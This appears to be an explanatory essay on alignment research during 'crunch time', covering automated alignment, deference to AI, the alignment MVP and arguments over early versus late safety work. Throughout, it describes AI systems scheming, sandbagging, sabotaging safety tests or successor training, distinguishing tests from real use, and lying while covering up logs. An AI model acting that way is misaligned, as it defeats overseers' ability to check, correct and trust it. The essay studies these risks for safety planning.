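# Alignment research during crunch time and the use of AI to align more powerful AI

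## What crunch time is and what AI would be used for in it

In writing on AI safety, crunch time is the months or few years when AI systems greatly speed up AI research but are still under human control. The leading AI companies plan to use some of these systems' labour to make the next, more powerful systems safe. Their main aim is alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, even when no one can check it. How well they do this could matter a great deal, because the systems at the end of this period may be too capable for anyone to correct.

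Automated alignment research is alignment research in which AI systems do much or all of the work, from ideas through experiments to analysis. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches how such a programme would run. Many copies of a current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming, meaning pretending to be aligned while pursuing power or other goals of its own. Then the successor joins the work, people hand over a larger part of it, and the next round begins. The process can only start if the first agent is not scheming, because that agent supplies the evidence about the second. Each increase in capability also has to be small enough for the older system to handle.

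The same chain can also pass on misalignment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned agent skews the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would have exposed the problem. Each generation is then more capable than the last and still misaligned.

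### Where the phrase comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI risk, used "crunch time" to mean a much longer period. In the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, he is asked whether clever people may still do anything with their lives besides working on advanced AI or earning money to fund that work. He replies that "this is crunch time for the entire human species" and compares it to the hour before a final exam. He guesses that it might last a decade, or 30 years.

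In 2021 Eli Tyre kept that broad meaning and added the term "final crunch time" for the last few months or years. He thought researchers should prepare for this period. Readers tended to drop the word "final", and Tyre later wished he had picked another term.

Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, uses "crunch time" in the narrow sense. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, she used it to mean the point at which AI has automated all or nearly all of AI research at a leading company, with perhaps six, 12 or 18 months left before superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The podcast The Cognitive Revolution reissued the interview as *It's Crunch Time* (2026), and its host added that Cotra had published a correction in March saying events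 were already starting to overtake her January forecasts.

Cotra agrees that people should use AI for safety as soon as it can help, but she singles out crunch time because she thinks the short time available changes which projects are worth starting. She also points out that AI systems in crunch time are by definition good at AI research, so a developer can use them to improve on their own weaknesses, for instance by building a version that is better at moral philosophy or at defence against pandemics.

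Alignment is only one of the uses Cotra has in mind. AI systems could also find and patch flaws in critical software before attackers find them, detect new pathogens faster, and help governments reach agreements. All of this would use early transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra argues that these other jobs are no safer to hand over than alignment research, even though they don't involve asking a suspect AI to investigate itself. An AI that may one day want to threaten people with a bioweapon has as much reason to botch biodefence as to botch alignment research. This seems right, and it means that the other uses depend on alignment.

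### Two feedback loops

The argument for automating safety work is largely about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains it in terms of two feedback loops, which the preceding essay in the series describes in more detail.

In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that produces more capable AI systems, which do better research. If each turn comes faster than the last, people in the field call the result an intelligence explosion. AI researchers remain divided over whether one is possible and how soon it could happen, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). But it is no longer a fringe worry. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan,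 Winter and others.

In the safety loop, people use AI labour to get better at handling AI. The labour can go into developing techniques for making systems safe, measuring how dangerous a given system is, or supporting capability restraint, which means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI, by one developer or many. Progress on any of these lets people safely use a somewhat more capable system, which can do more of the same work. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop will either outpace the capabilities loop or hold it back.

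Human safety researchers working at human speed would do neither. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives a sense of the gap. If AI does a share *p* of some work and does it *s* times faster than people, while people do the rest at their old pace, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As a made-up example, suppose AI works 50 times faster than people and does 95% of capabilities research but only half of safety research. Capabilities research would then run about 14 times faster than before, and safety research about twice as fast. Even faster AI would hardly help safety research, because with people still doing half the work, the speed-up can never exceed two.

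By the same arithmetic, the more of the process a company has automated, the more it gains by automating the rest, so companies are tempted to take people out of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

Humans, though slow, might still manage without automated safety work if alignment turns out to need little labour or if capability restraint gives them a lot of time. Some people also think AI labour will stay useless or unsafe for this work until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves.

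Carlsmith thinks the best place to be while the loops are running is the "AI for AI safety sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity given the precautions people have taken. A developer that can hold back capabilities for only a limited time would do well to use much of that time there, because each month of delay yields a great deal of useful AI labour. Carlsmith is wary of his own suggestion, because outsiders have good reason to doubt that a company that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment will do so.

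### The alignment MVP and deference

An alignment MVP is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith took the term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who adapted it in 2022 from the software term "minimum viable product". Aiming for an alignment MVP is attractive because building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP and then have its help with the rest. People may also be able to build the MVP even if they could never have built the superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith concedes that how much easier the MVP is remains open to dispute.

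He expects AI systems able to do first-rate alignment research to exist in time, because a system capable of escaping human control would probably be capable of that too. He is more concerned with elicitation, which means getting an AI system to use its full ability on a task. A scheming system might hold back its best work or sabotage it. Elicitation can also fail without scheming, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on.

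Deference, which some writers call hand-off, means letting AI systems do nearly all the safety work and make the strategic decisions, with no human able to check them fully. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that deference includes building successor systems and handling outside dangers, such as a rival's badly aligned AI.

People fairly often confuse an alignment MVP, which is a level of safe ability, with deference, which is a decision about who is in charge. A developer can have an alignment MVP and never defer to it, by letting the research run by itself while people evaluate it as it comes out and step in only when they see a problem. A developer can also defer without having an alignment MVP. Greenblatt allows that a developer with almost no time left might reasonably defer to systems that it thinks are probably scheming.

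A company can also defer to AI in stages. Pistillo and colleagues separate the execution of AI research from its review and from decision-making, and find that companies have handed over most of the execution. AI systems write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges. People still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions about whether to proceed, but by Anthropic's rating, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

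### Five choices

How well a developer uses AI in crunch time depends on five main choices: what share of AI labour goes to safety, which problems it works on, how people check the results, when to defer to the AI, and whether to stop if the evidence is bad.

Cotra guesses that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they put too small a share of their AI labour into safety. A company might have AI labour equal to 100,000 very able people and assign the equivalent of 100 of them, or 0.1%, to safety. That could be more than the human safety team it had before, but still very little relative to the pace of everything else. The company would do better to raise safety's share of its internal computing gradually as its systems improve, so that no one has to force through an enormous jump at the end. In February 2026, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies' stated plans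 contained no real figures for this.

A large share is of little use if it goes to the wrong problems. Some are scored problems, where a benchmark or another automatic test can measure progress. At the other extreme is hard-to-check work, which people must judge by thinking about it because neither experiment nor proof can settle it. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in between, where it resembles ordinary experimental science, and would have AI systems do a huge amount of that first. Experiments on how to catch a scheming model would be a good assignment, because the results also help people trust AI with the hard-to-check work later. Spending months raising the score on a safety benchmark that a schemer can pass would be a bad one. Customers will not correct this mistake, because a schemer that bides its time looks at least as good to them as an honest system.

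People can check an AI's research by examining the work itself or the process that produced it, and most real evaluation mixes the two. A careful team would have experts read the output, test the AI on problems the experts can grade, and study how far its good conduct carries over to problems they can't. In a careless team, a tired reviewer might approve a persuasive report because another copy of the same model had already approved it. Cotra warns that people slow the work down if they check everything, but may hand the AI systems the power to take over if they check very little. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week.

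In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt advises deferring only to systems slightly above the minimum ability needed to automate safety research and strategy. He thinks more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee, and that systems only as able as top human experts would already be very fast, perhaps more than 30 times human speed. A careful developer would therefore choose such a system, test it thoroughly, and have people keep doing the tasks it is bad at. A developer could also make the mistake of gradually deferring to a much stronger system because each small delegation saves time. It may deny that it is deferring, since the word sounds alarming.

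The last choice is whether to stop. If the research turns up strong evidence that the current model is sabotaging safety experiments, a responsible developer would halt the next training run and tell outsiders why. A developer could also slow down without halting, since, as Cotra points out, it can devote anywhere from nearly all to none of its AI labour to making AI more capable. An irresponsible developer would ask its AI for strategic advice, be told to slow down, and carry on anyway. In Greenblatt's numerical example, its leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk.

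### Will AI labour matter, and would extra research?

The claim that AI labour will matter in crunch time is separate from the claim that extra research effort during that period would change how developers use that labour. People often argue for the first and treat the second as proved. AI systems could do 99% of all safety research in the period while another thousand researchers made no difference, perhaps because a chief executive had already fixed the share of resources for safety, or because the systems would have done good work anyway. Conversely, AI labour might prove disappointing, and a small team might still produce the experiment that persuades a company to stop. Carlsmith makes the related point that automated research well short of an alignment MVP can still supply evidence of danger.

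The extra effort could come from engineers who leave capabilities work for safety, or from computing time for more copies of a model. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of her organisation's grant money went to salaries, and that within a few years most of it might instead pay for AI systems to do similar work. Human and AI effort can't simply be swapped, because more AI research produces more output for someone to check, and additional people could do some of that checking.

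This reasoning could also be circular. When a company doubles the AI labour it uses for alignment, it adds research effort, but it also changes the first of the five choices. In that sense, extra effort necessarily changes how AI is used. The harder question is whether the added research would then improve the other four choices.

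## The case that extra research in crunch time could decide the outcome

Carlsmith, Cotra and Greenblatt all think that the amount and quality of safety work in crunch time could affect whether AI takes over. None of them sets out the whole argument for extra effort in one place, but its parts appear in their writings and interviews. Most alignment labour will be done during crunch time, because that is when AI systems can do it. The systems that need aligning will exist by then, so researchers can experiment on them instead of guessing what they will be like. Developers will also make the five choices about how to use AI during this period, when they have the evidence available. Whatever they get right early on will help with every later generation of systems.

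In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra points out that people have often used the technology that caused a problem to help solve it, though the plan to do this with AI can sound absurd. Cars helped criminals, but the police got cars too. Computers made hacking possible, and people now use them to look for the flaws that hackers exploit. She thinks people find it easier to picture a new technology's dangers in detail than the defences it will make possible. She admits that the comparison is limited, because nobody had to work out how to counter getaway cars within 12 months.

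### Why so much would depend on a short period

The claim about labour doesn't require brilliant AI. A commenter on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, thinks that AI systems without any interesting ideas could speed up safety work five to ten times if they could do week-long machine-learning tasks on their own and were cheap and fast enough. The commenter is almost certainly Greenblatt, whom another participant had called into the discussion.

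By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speed-up is possible only if AI does at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold speed-up only if it does at least 90%, however fast the AI is. A critic in the same discussion doubts that routine tasks make up so much of the important work. Researchers often have to understand the details of an experiment to learn anything from it, and someone has to find the AI's mistakes. The critic thinks "real alignment" depends on a human coming to understand intelligence and agency deeply, and that week-long experiments will not produce that understanding. Greenblatt replies that ordinary machine-learning research can improve the odds without it. A large amount of AI labour is therefore of great value only if he is right about the kind of labour alignment needs.

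Cotra gives some support to his side. She says that much of safety research looks very similar to ordinary machine-learning research, and that her friends who get large speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. This is an impression, not a measurement, but she led the funding of such research.

Access to the systems is probably a better reason for optimism than the number of research hours. Carlsmith describes experimental alignment research as unusually well placed among the sciences. Researchers can examine the inside of a model as well as its behaviour, and they can run experiments at computer speed, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Many of these experiments also need less computing power than capabilities research. That advantage could vanish if scheming comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because researchers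 would then have to test different versions of a very expensive process.

The short post *Slowing AI* lists other things that change near the end. Researchers will have a clearer idea of what the critical systems look like, so they can set better priorities. Developers will also be able to spend the extra resources needed to make a system safe (the "alignment tax"), which they can't do before they have the system. But the field will be more crowded, and the post says it is unclear exactly how the value of time near the end differs from its value earlier.

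The critic under Clymer's post asked Greenblatt why funders shouldn't pay for a billion dollars' worth of ordinary machine-learning research now if it is so useful. Greenblatt replied that some of the work can and should start early, but that much of it is far easier with powerful systems to experiment on. He added that the work isn't easy to check or to scale up with money. This is a fair answer, but as the critic noticed, it also counts against Greenblatt's own case. If funders can't easily tell whether human researchers are doing this work well, a developer may have the same trouble with AI systems.

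The choices also come late. A company can write down in advance when it would defer to an AI system or stop because of sabotage, but it can't know whether a particular system meets those conditions until it has built it. Someone who produces good evidence in the month of the decision may therefore have more influence than someone who published a general argument five years earlier. *Slowing AI* cautions, however, that many of the advantages of the late period depend on people realising that they are in it.

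### How an early gain could carry over

If each generation of AI systems helps to align the next, as Cotra hopes, small improvements can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five generations and a developer has a 90% chance of aligning each one if it aligned the one before. Its chance of aligning all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If better methods raise the chance to 95% at every step, the total rises to about 77%. If they help only with the first generation, it rises to about 62%. Most of the benefit in this example depends on the methods continuing to work on later generations.

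It is hard to say whether they would keep working. Clymer compares the people in charge to the sweepers in curling, who brush the ice in front of a moving stone to guide it. People would use tasks they can grade to train AI systems to improve their beliefs as well as the best humans do and to report their findings honestly. The systems would then continue doing this on tasks that people can't grade, while watching one another for signs of misalignment and fixing any they find. Clymer says this fails if the systems are badly misaligned to begin with. A commenter objects that training systems to look well behaved would leave many of them with unsettled goals, and that a group of such systems correcting one another would be "absolute chaos". Clymer answers that human societies are also made up of people with messy goals, and still tend to improve.

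That comparison seems too generous, because people have had thousands of years to learn how other people go wrong. But the chain doesn't have to depend entirely on AI systems correcting themselves. Carlsmith accepts that new capabilities can bring problems that weaker systems never had, but thinks people can study those problems too, as long as the new system can't take over immediately. Some gains will also last longer than others. A good procedure for testing lie detectors will probably still be useful on the next model, though a lie detector tuned to the current one may not be.

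### The alignment MVP as an easier target

Extra research in crunch time is much more promising because researchers can aim for an alignment MVP first, rather than having to work out directly how to align a superintelligence. Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by how hard it would be for humans to align a superintelligence directly, but he now thinks this was the wrong question.

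His claim that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence is close to true by definition. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so the easiest kind of MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.

Carlsmith assumes that weaker systems are no harder to align than a superintelligence. This alone doesn't show that they are easier, but it seems to him that an MVP would be much easier to build. One reason to agree is that a system at the level of top human experts is much less likely than a superintelligence to be in a position to take over, so people can test it and correct their mistakes.

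One objection is that getting a system of top human ability to do alignment research safely already involves nearly all of the difficulty. Carlsmith mentions this view but doubts it, because he expects superintelligence to raise many problems of its own. If the view is right, though, people would have to solve almost the whole problem before they got any help they could trust. An MVP could also be faster than the best humans but no better. Carlsmith concedes that his hope of an MVP succeeding where humans would have failed makes most sense if the MVP is at least somewhat better than humans.

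Carlsmith thinks building an AI helper first is a good bet when the task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is significantly easier than doing the task. Folding a basket of laundry, for example, doesn't justify inventing a robot. He finds it plausible that alignment meets these conditions. He also points out that people already expect capabilities researchers to reach superintelligence by automating their research rather than doing it all by hand, and no one criticizes them for handing the work to AI.

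The value of extra research in crunch time depends heavily on what kind of work an MVP requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it mainly requires a very large amount of experimental research of the kind people already do, without major theoretical advances that no experiment could test. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which wouldn't require people to make much progress in physics themselves. If he is right, AI systems that are good at experiments but mediocre at deep thought could do most of the research.

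Even after building an MVP, the developer might have too little time to use it before more capable systems arrived, or might give it too little computing power, staff and attention from leaders. Carlsmith considers such failures extremely serious and says he has nothing fancy to suggest about them, only that people have to put in the resources and make the time. This part of his argument most directly supports extra effort, both before and after the MVP exists.

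### A guess that risk could fall from 50% to 5%

In the same exchange under Clymer's post, Greenblatt, if the comment is his, guesses that the risk of AI takeover would fall from 50% to 5% if developers did a very good job of carrying out huge amounts of ordinary machine-learning research at the relevant time. They would also need to do some conceptual work, but it wouldn't require a deep understanding of intelligence. The research would aim to prevent "egregious misalignment", where an AI system deliberately makes tests misleading or does dangerous things that its developers obviously didn't intend.

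This is a guess. The comment gives no calculation for either figure and calls the total reduction in risk unclear, though apparently substantial. The critic replied that a 90% cut can't be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. Two methods that each fail 30% of the time will both fail only 9% of the time if their failures are independent, but as much as 30% of the time if one hidden flaw defeats both. A model's ability to tell tests from real use might be such a flaw. The critic also thought that much of the risk would come from mistakes in controlling the AI systems while they did the research, including letting a misaligned system train or modify another powerful one.

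Greenblatt's own forecast is higher than the lower figure. He told his colleague Buck Shlegeris on the Redwood Research podcast that the probability of misaligned AI takeover was about 35%. That would make sense if he expects developers to do some of the work but not very well. However, he gave the two estimates on different occasions, so he may instead have changed his mind about the baseline.

Extra research would also not account for the whole fall of 45 percentage points. The guess is about an enormous and excellent research programme, and companies will do some of that anyway. Additional people or computing power could only account for the rest of the fall, which might be a small part of the total.

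### How many futures extra effort could change

A simple calculation helps to show where people disagree. As an illustration, sort the possible futures into three groups. In one, AI takes over whatever researchers do in crunch time. In another, things go well whatever they do. The remaining share, *m*, consists of futures in which the outcome depends on their work. If extra effort raises the chance of success within this middle group from *p* to *q*, the overall chance of success rises by

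*m*(*q* − *p*).

If *m* is 0.4 and the chance of success in the middle group rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the overall chance of success rises by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If *m* is only 0.05, the same improvement adds 0.75 points.

People who favour extra research in crunch time believe that *m* is large, because the first systems to align will be about as capable as humans and experiments can teach people a lot about them. They also believe that *q* − *p* is large enough to matter, because developers will still have important choices to make and few people will be working on them. Those who think the decisive work must come earlier expect *m* to be small by the start of crunch time, or expect late effort to achieve little in the middle group unless people have prepared for it. Those who think extra research would change little can accept that *m* is large but believe that *q*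 − *p* is close to zero, perhaps because AI systems would do the useful work anyway or because a company's leaders have already made up their minds.

The calculation also shows that the 50%-to-5% guess relies on strong assumptions. Since *q* − *p* can't be more than 1, a gain of 45 points requires *m* to be at least 0.45. A final risk of 5% also requires that crunch-time research be unable to save at most one future in 20. Anyone who thinks alignment needs a deep theory that people don't yet have and can't find quickly will reject the second assumption.

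Nobody can observe *m*, and it depends on how much effort is available. A hundred more researchers might fail to save a future they could have saved with another year. Cotra would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take ten years or more instead of one, and she thinks much of what people would do with that time is use AI for safety work. Extra research and capability restraint may therefore be worth more together than separately. Given the stakes, even 0.75 points would be a remarkable achievement for a few hundred people, so a small *m* wouldn't by itself make their work a waste.

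### What a few more people could do

Extra people would matter because they could improve how AI labour is used, rather than because of the hours they added. If a company has AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers, 20 newcomers add 0.2%. But suppose the 20 discover that a tenth of the AI labour is going into improving a score that a scheming system can fake. If they get the company to use that labour for something better, they redirect the equivalent of 1,000 researchers' work.

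A small group could do this by choosing better problems. Carlsmith thinks that even if experiments supply most of what an alignment MVP needs, conceptual work can still help people set an overall strategy and decide between experimental projects. A small group can do a fair amount of that work. It can also do the dull work of making AI good at a specific task, such as building tools around a model or fixing problems in its training. AI systems are generally much better at tasks that have received this kind of effort. Companies have a strong reason to put that effort into coding, which customers pay for, and less reason to put it into the stranger parts of alignment research.

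Designing tests is another job for a few capable people. Clymer suggests keeping alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of a model's training data, then seeing how much of it the model can discover for itself. AI systems would do nearly all the work, but somebody has to think of the test, decide which discoveries count, and persuade the company to pay for the training. AI systems that do research already benefit from this kind of human preparation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, and the best methods reduced them significantly. But public benchmarks for such failures already existed, so the AI systems didn't have to work out what to measure.

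Someone also has to interpret the results. A safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for some use, combines many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. Carlsmith regards this as at least partly conceptual work, however many experiments go into it. Errors here are also more serious than in capabilities research. A company can retry a failed training run, but it may not get another chance after trusting a seriously flawed safety case.

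A small team has this sort of influence only while its members judge such things better than the AI systems do and the company lets them redirect the labour. If nobody acts on their reports, twenty people add only their 0.2%.

### Whether more research would lead to better choices

This is the weakest part of the case, because extra research bears on some of the five choices much more than on others. It can improve which problems AI systems work on and how people check the results, since researchers have a large say in both. It can also give a company better grounds for deciding whether to defer to a system. But leaders decide what share of AI labour goes to safety and whether to stop, and they will be under heavy pressure from competitors. Cotra's main fear is that companies will give safety too small a share, and extra research wouldn't obviously prevent that.

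The earlier illustration included this problem in *q* − *p* without showing it separately. Suppose that in the middle group developers fail half the time, always because they trust a system that they shouldn't. Extra research uncovers the danger in 60% of those cases, and leaders act on the warning half the time, which prevents the failure. The chance of success then rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, as before. If leaders act on only one warning in ten, the same research raises it by only 0.03, and the overall gain drops from 6 percentage points to 1.2.

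Researchers might address this by making the safe choice cheaper. A chief executive who would never halt a training run for a year might adopt a training method that makes scheming less likely and adds a few per cent to the cost. Leaders would need little courage to adopt such a method, but a finding that the only safe course is to stop would help only if they had the courage to act on it.

Publicity could also help. Cotra thinks that a warning about an intelligence explosion would have to start a society-wide conversation, as the warning about COVID did. She would rather have companies publish their evidence than send it only to a government agency, which might have too few technical staff to interpret it quickly. Outside experts could then examine the evidence, and it would carry great weight if a well-known sceptic changed his mind after seeing the data. She also wants companies to report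 their most worrying incidents of misalignment, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. Such reports would embarrass the companies, so researchers who find the best evidence may not be free to share it.

More research could also make the choices worse, in which case *q* would be lower than *p*. For example, a company might defer to a scheming system because it had passed an impressive but faulty set of tests. Carlsmith worries that companies will use the idea of AI-assisted safety as cover for dangerous work, and that it will make people complacent about how much they still have to do themselves. He is less concerned that safety research will speed up capabilities, because it would add little to the large resources already going into them. He may be underestimating this risk in crunch time, when capabilities researchers could immediately use any method of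 getting more reliable research out of AI systems. Extra people who try to break the company's own tests are less likely to help capabilities research, though if they find nothing, the company may trust the tests more than it should.

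## The case that the decisive work has to be done beforehand

Safety researchers in crunch time will know far more about the dangerous systems than anyone does today, but they will have very little time. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people overestimate how much the extra knowledge will help and don't take the time pressure seriously enough.

By "endgame safety" he means the safety work that people couldn't or didn't do in advance. They have to do it just before or after they start experimenting with the kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could get irreversibly out of control. AGI is AI with the broad abilities of a person. He agrees that this work is important and that some of it can't come earlier. Nobody can work out what a bug in a line of code would do until someone has written the line. But he doesn't think it follows that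 people should bring the endgame forward or save their resources for it.

### Hurrying towards the endgame

Byrnes sees no reason to rush to the endgame, since it will come sooner or later. Bringing it forward by ten years would be like making every safety researcher hibernate for ten years. They would do the same endgame work when they woke up, but would have lost the work they could have done in the meantime.

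After a commenter complained that hardly anyone believes the argument Byrnes was attacking, Byrnes apologised for his tone and added a more sensible version, close to one that Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah have made. If AGI arrives after many more years of growth in computing power, its developers could immediately run it on a huge scale, and the endgame would be very short. An earlier endgame might therefore be slower. Byrnes finds this argument fragile because it depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI people will hit in which order. He also thinks the world already has far more computing power than AGI will need once someone knows how to build it.

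Another commenter argues that an earlier endgame would have more automated safety research in it. Suppose three companies have the most powerful models and one of them cares mainly about safety, so that perhaps a third of all automated research goes to alignment. Two years later, five more companies that care little about safety have caught up, and the share is down to an eighth. The commenter admits that the argument rests on several assumptions, including that AI systems are good at alignment research and aligned enough to do it. It also assumes that a company that cares about safety spends its AI labour on safety, which may not be true, given Cotra's worry about 0.1% shares.

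The disagreement affects what researchers tell each other. Byrnes sometimes refuses to tell other safety researchers how he expects AGI to work, because a correct answer might speed up its arrival. They protest that knowing would help their work. He would rather they worked on something else until somebody publishes the answer. A commenter replied that nobody can solve an engineering problem without being free to talk about it.

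### Work that more people can't speed up

Byrnes argues that researchers will have very little time in the endgame, because someone less careful will probably deploy AGI if they don't. They will have early versions of the dangerous systems to test by then, which makes saving resources for that period more appealing, but hiring ten times as many people rarely gets a job done ten times faster.

He expects conceptual research in particular to take years, however many people work on it. Getting a counterintuitive idea accepted can take years more, and he thinks some opponents of evolution and plate tectonics had to die before those ideas were accepted. If safety turns out to need complicated software tools, people will have to design, build and debug them. A company that hires in a rush will get people who know less and need training. Safety research done now therefore also helps by increasing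 the number of people who are ready for the endgame.

Early findings can also influence which kind of AI people build. Once everyone knows one route to AGI and is near the end of it, a safer route has little chance of catching up. Byrnes points out that researchers could have a deceptive system whose failure they can reproduce at will and still not know how to fix it. They might train it to hide the deception better, thinking they had removed it. Or they might realise too late that they should abandon the whole approach and start again.

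This last point is a serious problem for the case for late research. Access to the real systems makes problems easier to find, but the solution may be practical only if the right decision was made earlier.

One supporter of Byrnes's post grants that alignment research needs some progress in capabilities. In this supporter's view, if machine learning had stood still for 50 years after 2007, alignment researchers would eventually have run out of things to learn, but the field is nowhere near that point.

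Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, illustrates the argument about time with a toy model. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of these are in five-year pieces that people can work on side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are in four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 person-years but brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short to finish the slow pieces.

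Soares uses the model to criticize researchers who defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks they are using up a scarce kind of time on a kind of work that is already plentiful. He expects a handful of years at most between the first weak AGI and the end. He also doesn't think strong alignment researchers can combine their efforts as a construction crew does, because each new one tends to set off in a new direction.

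The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the 25-year pieces existing. A commenter objected that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually hard to divide among many people, whereas engineering sped up enormously in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once someone had worked that out. Soares says that observing how current systems behave is easy to divide up, but work that needs a good theory is not. So he and Greenblatt mainly disagree about how much theory alignment requires.

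### Ord's reasons for and against working early

The philosopher Toby Ord weighs both sides more evenly in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so someone working on it now may pick the wrong risk or the wrong part of it, or do work that others would have done anyway. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

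But Ord lists several kinds of work that gain from an early start. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. People who improve their own skills early have longer to use them. An hour of recruiting others to a cause might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Ord also lists "serial depth", Soares's point that some work has to be done in successive stages, though he is least certain about this factor. His examples from the business literature suggest starting at most a couple of years ahead.

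Ord's argument only partly supports Byrnes. It favours early training and recruitment, but it supports early technical research mainly when that research helps with either of them, for instance by showing whether a risk is real or by making the field respectable to academics.

But when Ord wrote this, the experts he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. His reason to wait weakens as the time left shrinks. A commenter on Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, and notes that it is easier to aim work at a near date because less will have changed by then. On that forecast, Ord's reasoning would support moving a good deal of labour from recruitment into research. But Ord warns in the same essay that nobody should be confident about the date, and he wants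 people to plan a mixture of work to suit that uncertainty.

### Whether early work adds or multiplies

The value of early research also depends on how it combines with AI labour. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two simple models. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it makes no difference whether humans or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge AI systems' research, and the better they understand the subject, the more useful that research is.

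Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let *H* be the early human work, equal to 100 units. If AI adds 10,000 units, the total is

*H* + 10,000 = 10,100.

Doubling the early work raises this to 10,200, or by about 1%. But if AI multiplies the early work a hundredfold, the total is

100 × *H* = 10,000,

and doubling the early work doubles it to 20,000. Gietelink Oldenziel's own guess at the multiplier is ten, but its size doesn't affect the result, since doubling *H* doubles the total whatever the multiplier is. The truth could easily lie in between. If the total grew with the square root of *H*, for example, doubling the early work would raise it by about 41%.

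The additive model seems to suit work that AI systems could soon do themselves, such as running many variations of an experiment or writing routine code. The multiplicative model suits work that makes people better at choosing problems and recognising good answers. A commenter under Gietelink Oldenziel's post says that language models help only on subjects the commenter already almost understands, because the models usually give a series of convincing wrong answers before the right one. The commenter also suggests that some people's competence may be negative, in which case AI would multiply their mistakes.

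Methods of overseeing AI may help with more problems than knowledge of any one subject does. Another commenter argues that people's ability to supervise AI on a particular problem won't be the bottleneck for long, and that developers will more often hold back a powerful model because they can't stop it from causing a catastrophe. Better monitoring would let them use that model on everyone's problems. A sceptic in the same discussion doubts that anyone can tell how much safer monitoring makes a model, because nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe scientifically. The sceptic thinks that only basic research could change this.

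The multiplicative model is a reason to start early only if the understanding takes a long time to acquire, because someone who gained the same understanding in the first week of crunch time would get the same multiplier. The argument therefore depends on Byrnes being right about calendar time.

### What people would do to prepare

Tyre, who introduced the term "final crunch time", accepts for the sake of argument that most alignment work will happen in the last few years, and asks what people should do before then. By that time, alignment researchers would need to have access to the most advanced systems and be in positions where developers would adopt their work. They should already have studied the subjects they will need, which certainly include machine learning and might include computer security or geopolitics. Tyre expects powerful new AI tools to appear every month or faster, so researchers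 should practise picking up unfamiliar tools, and some people should work full-time on teaching others to use them. He also suggests spending a week or a month each year working as productively as possible regardless of cost, and finding out in advance how much rest produces the best work.

Most of the items on Tyre's list, including the advice about rest, stay useful whatever the dangerous systems look like. In Ord's terms, nearly all of them are self-improvement.

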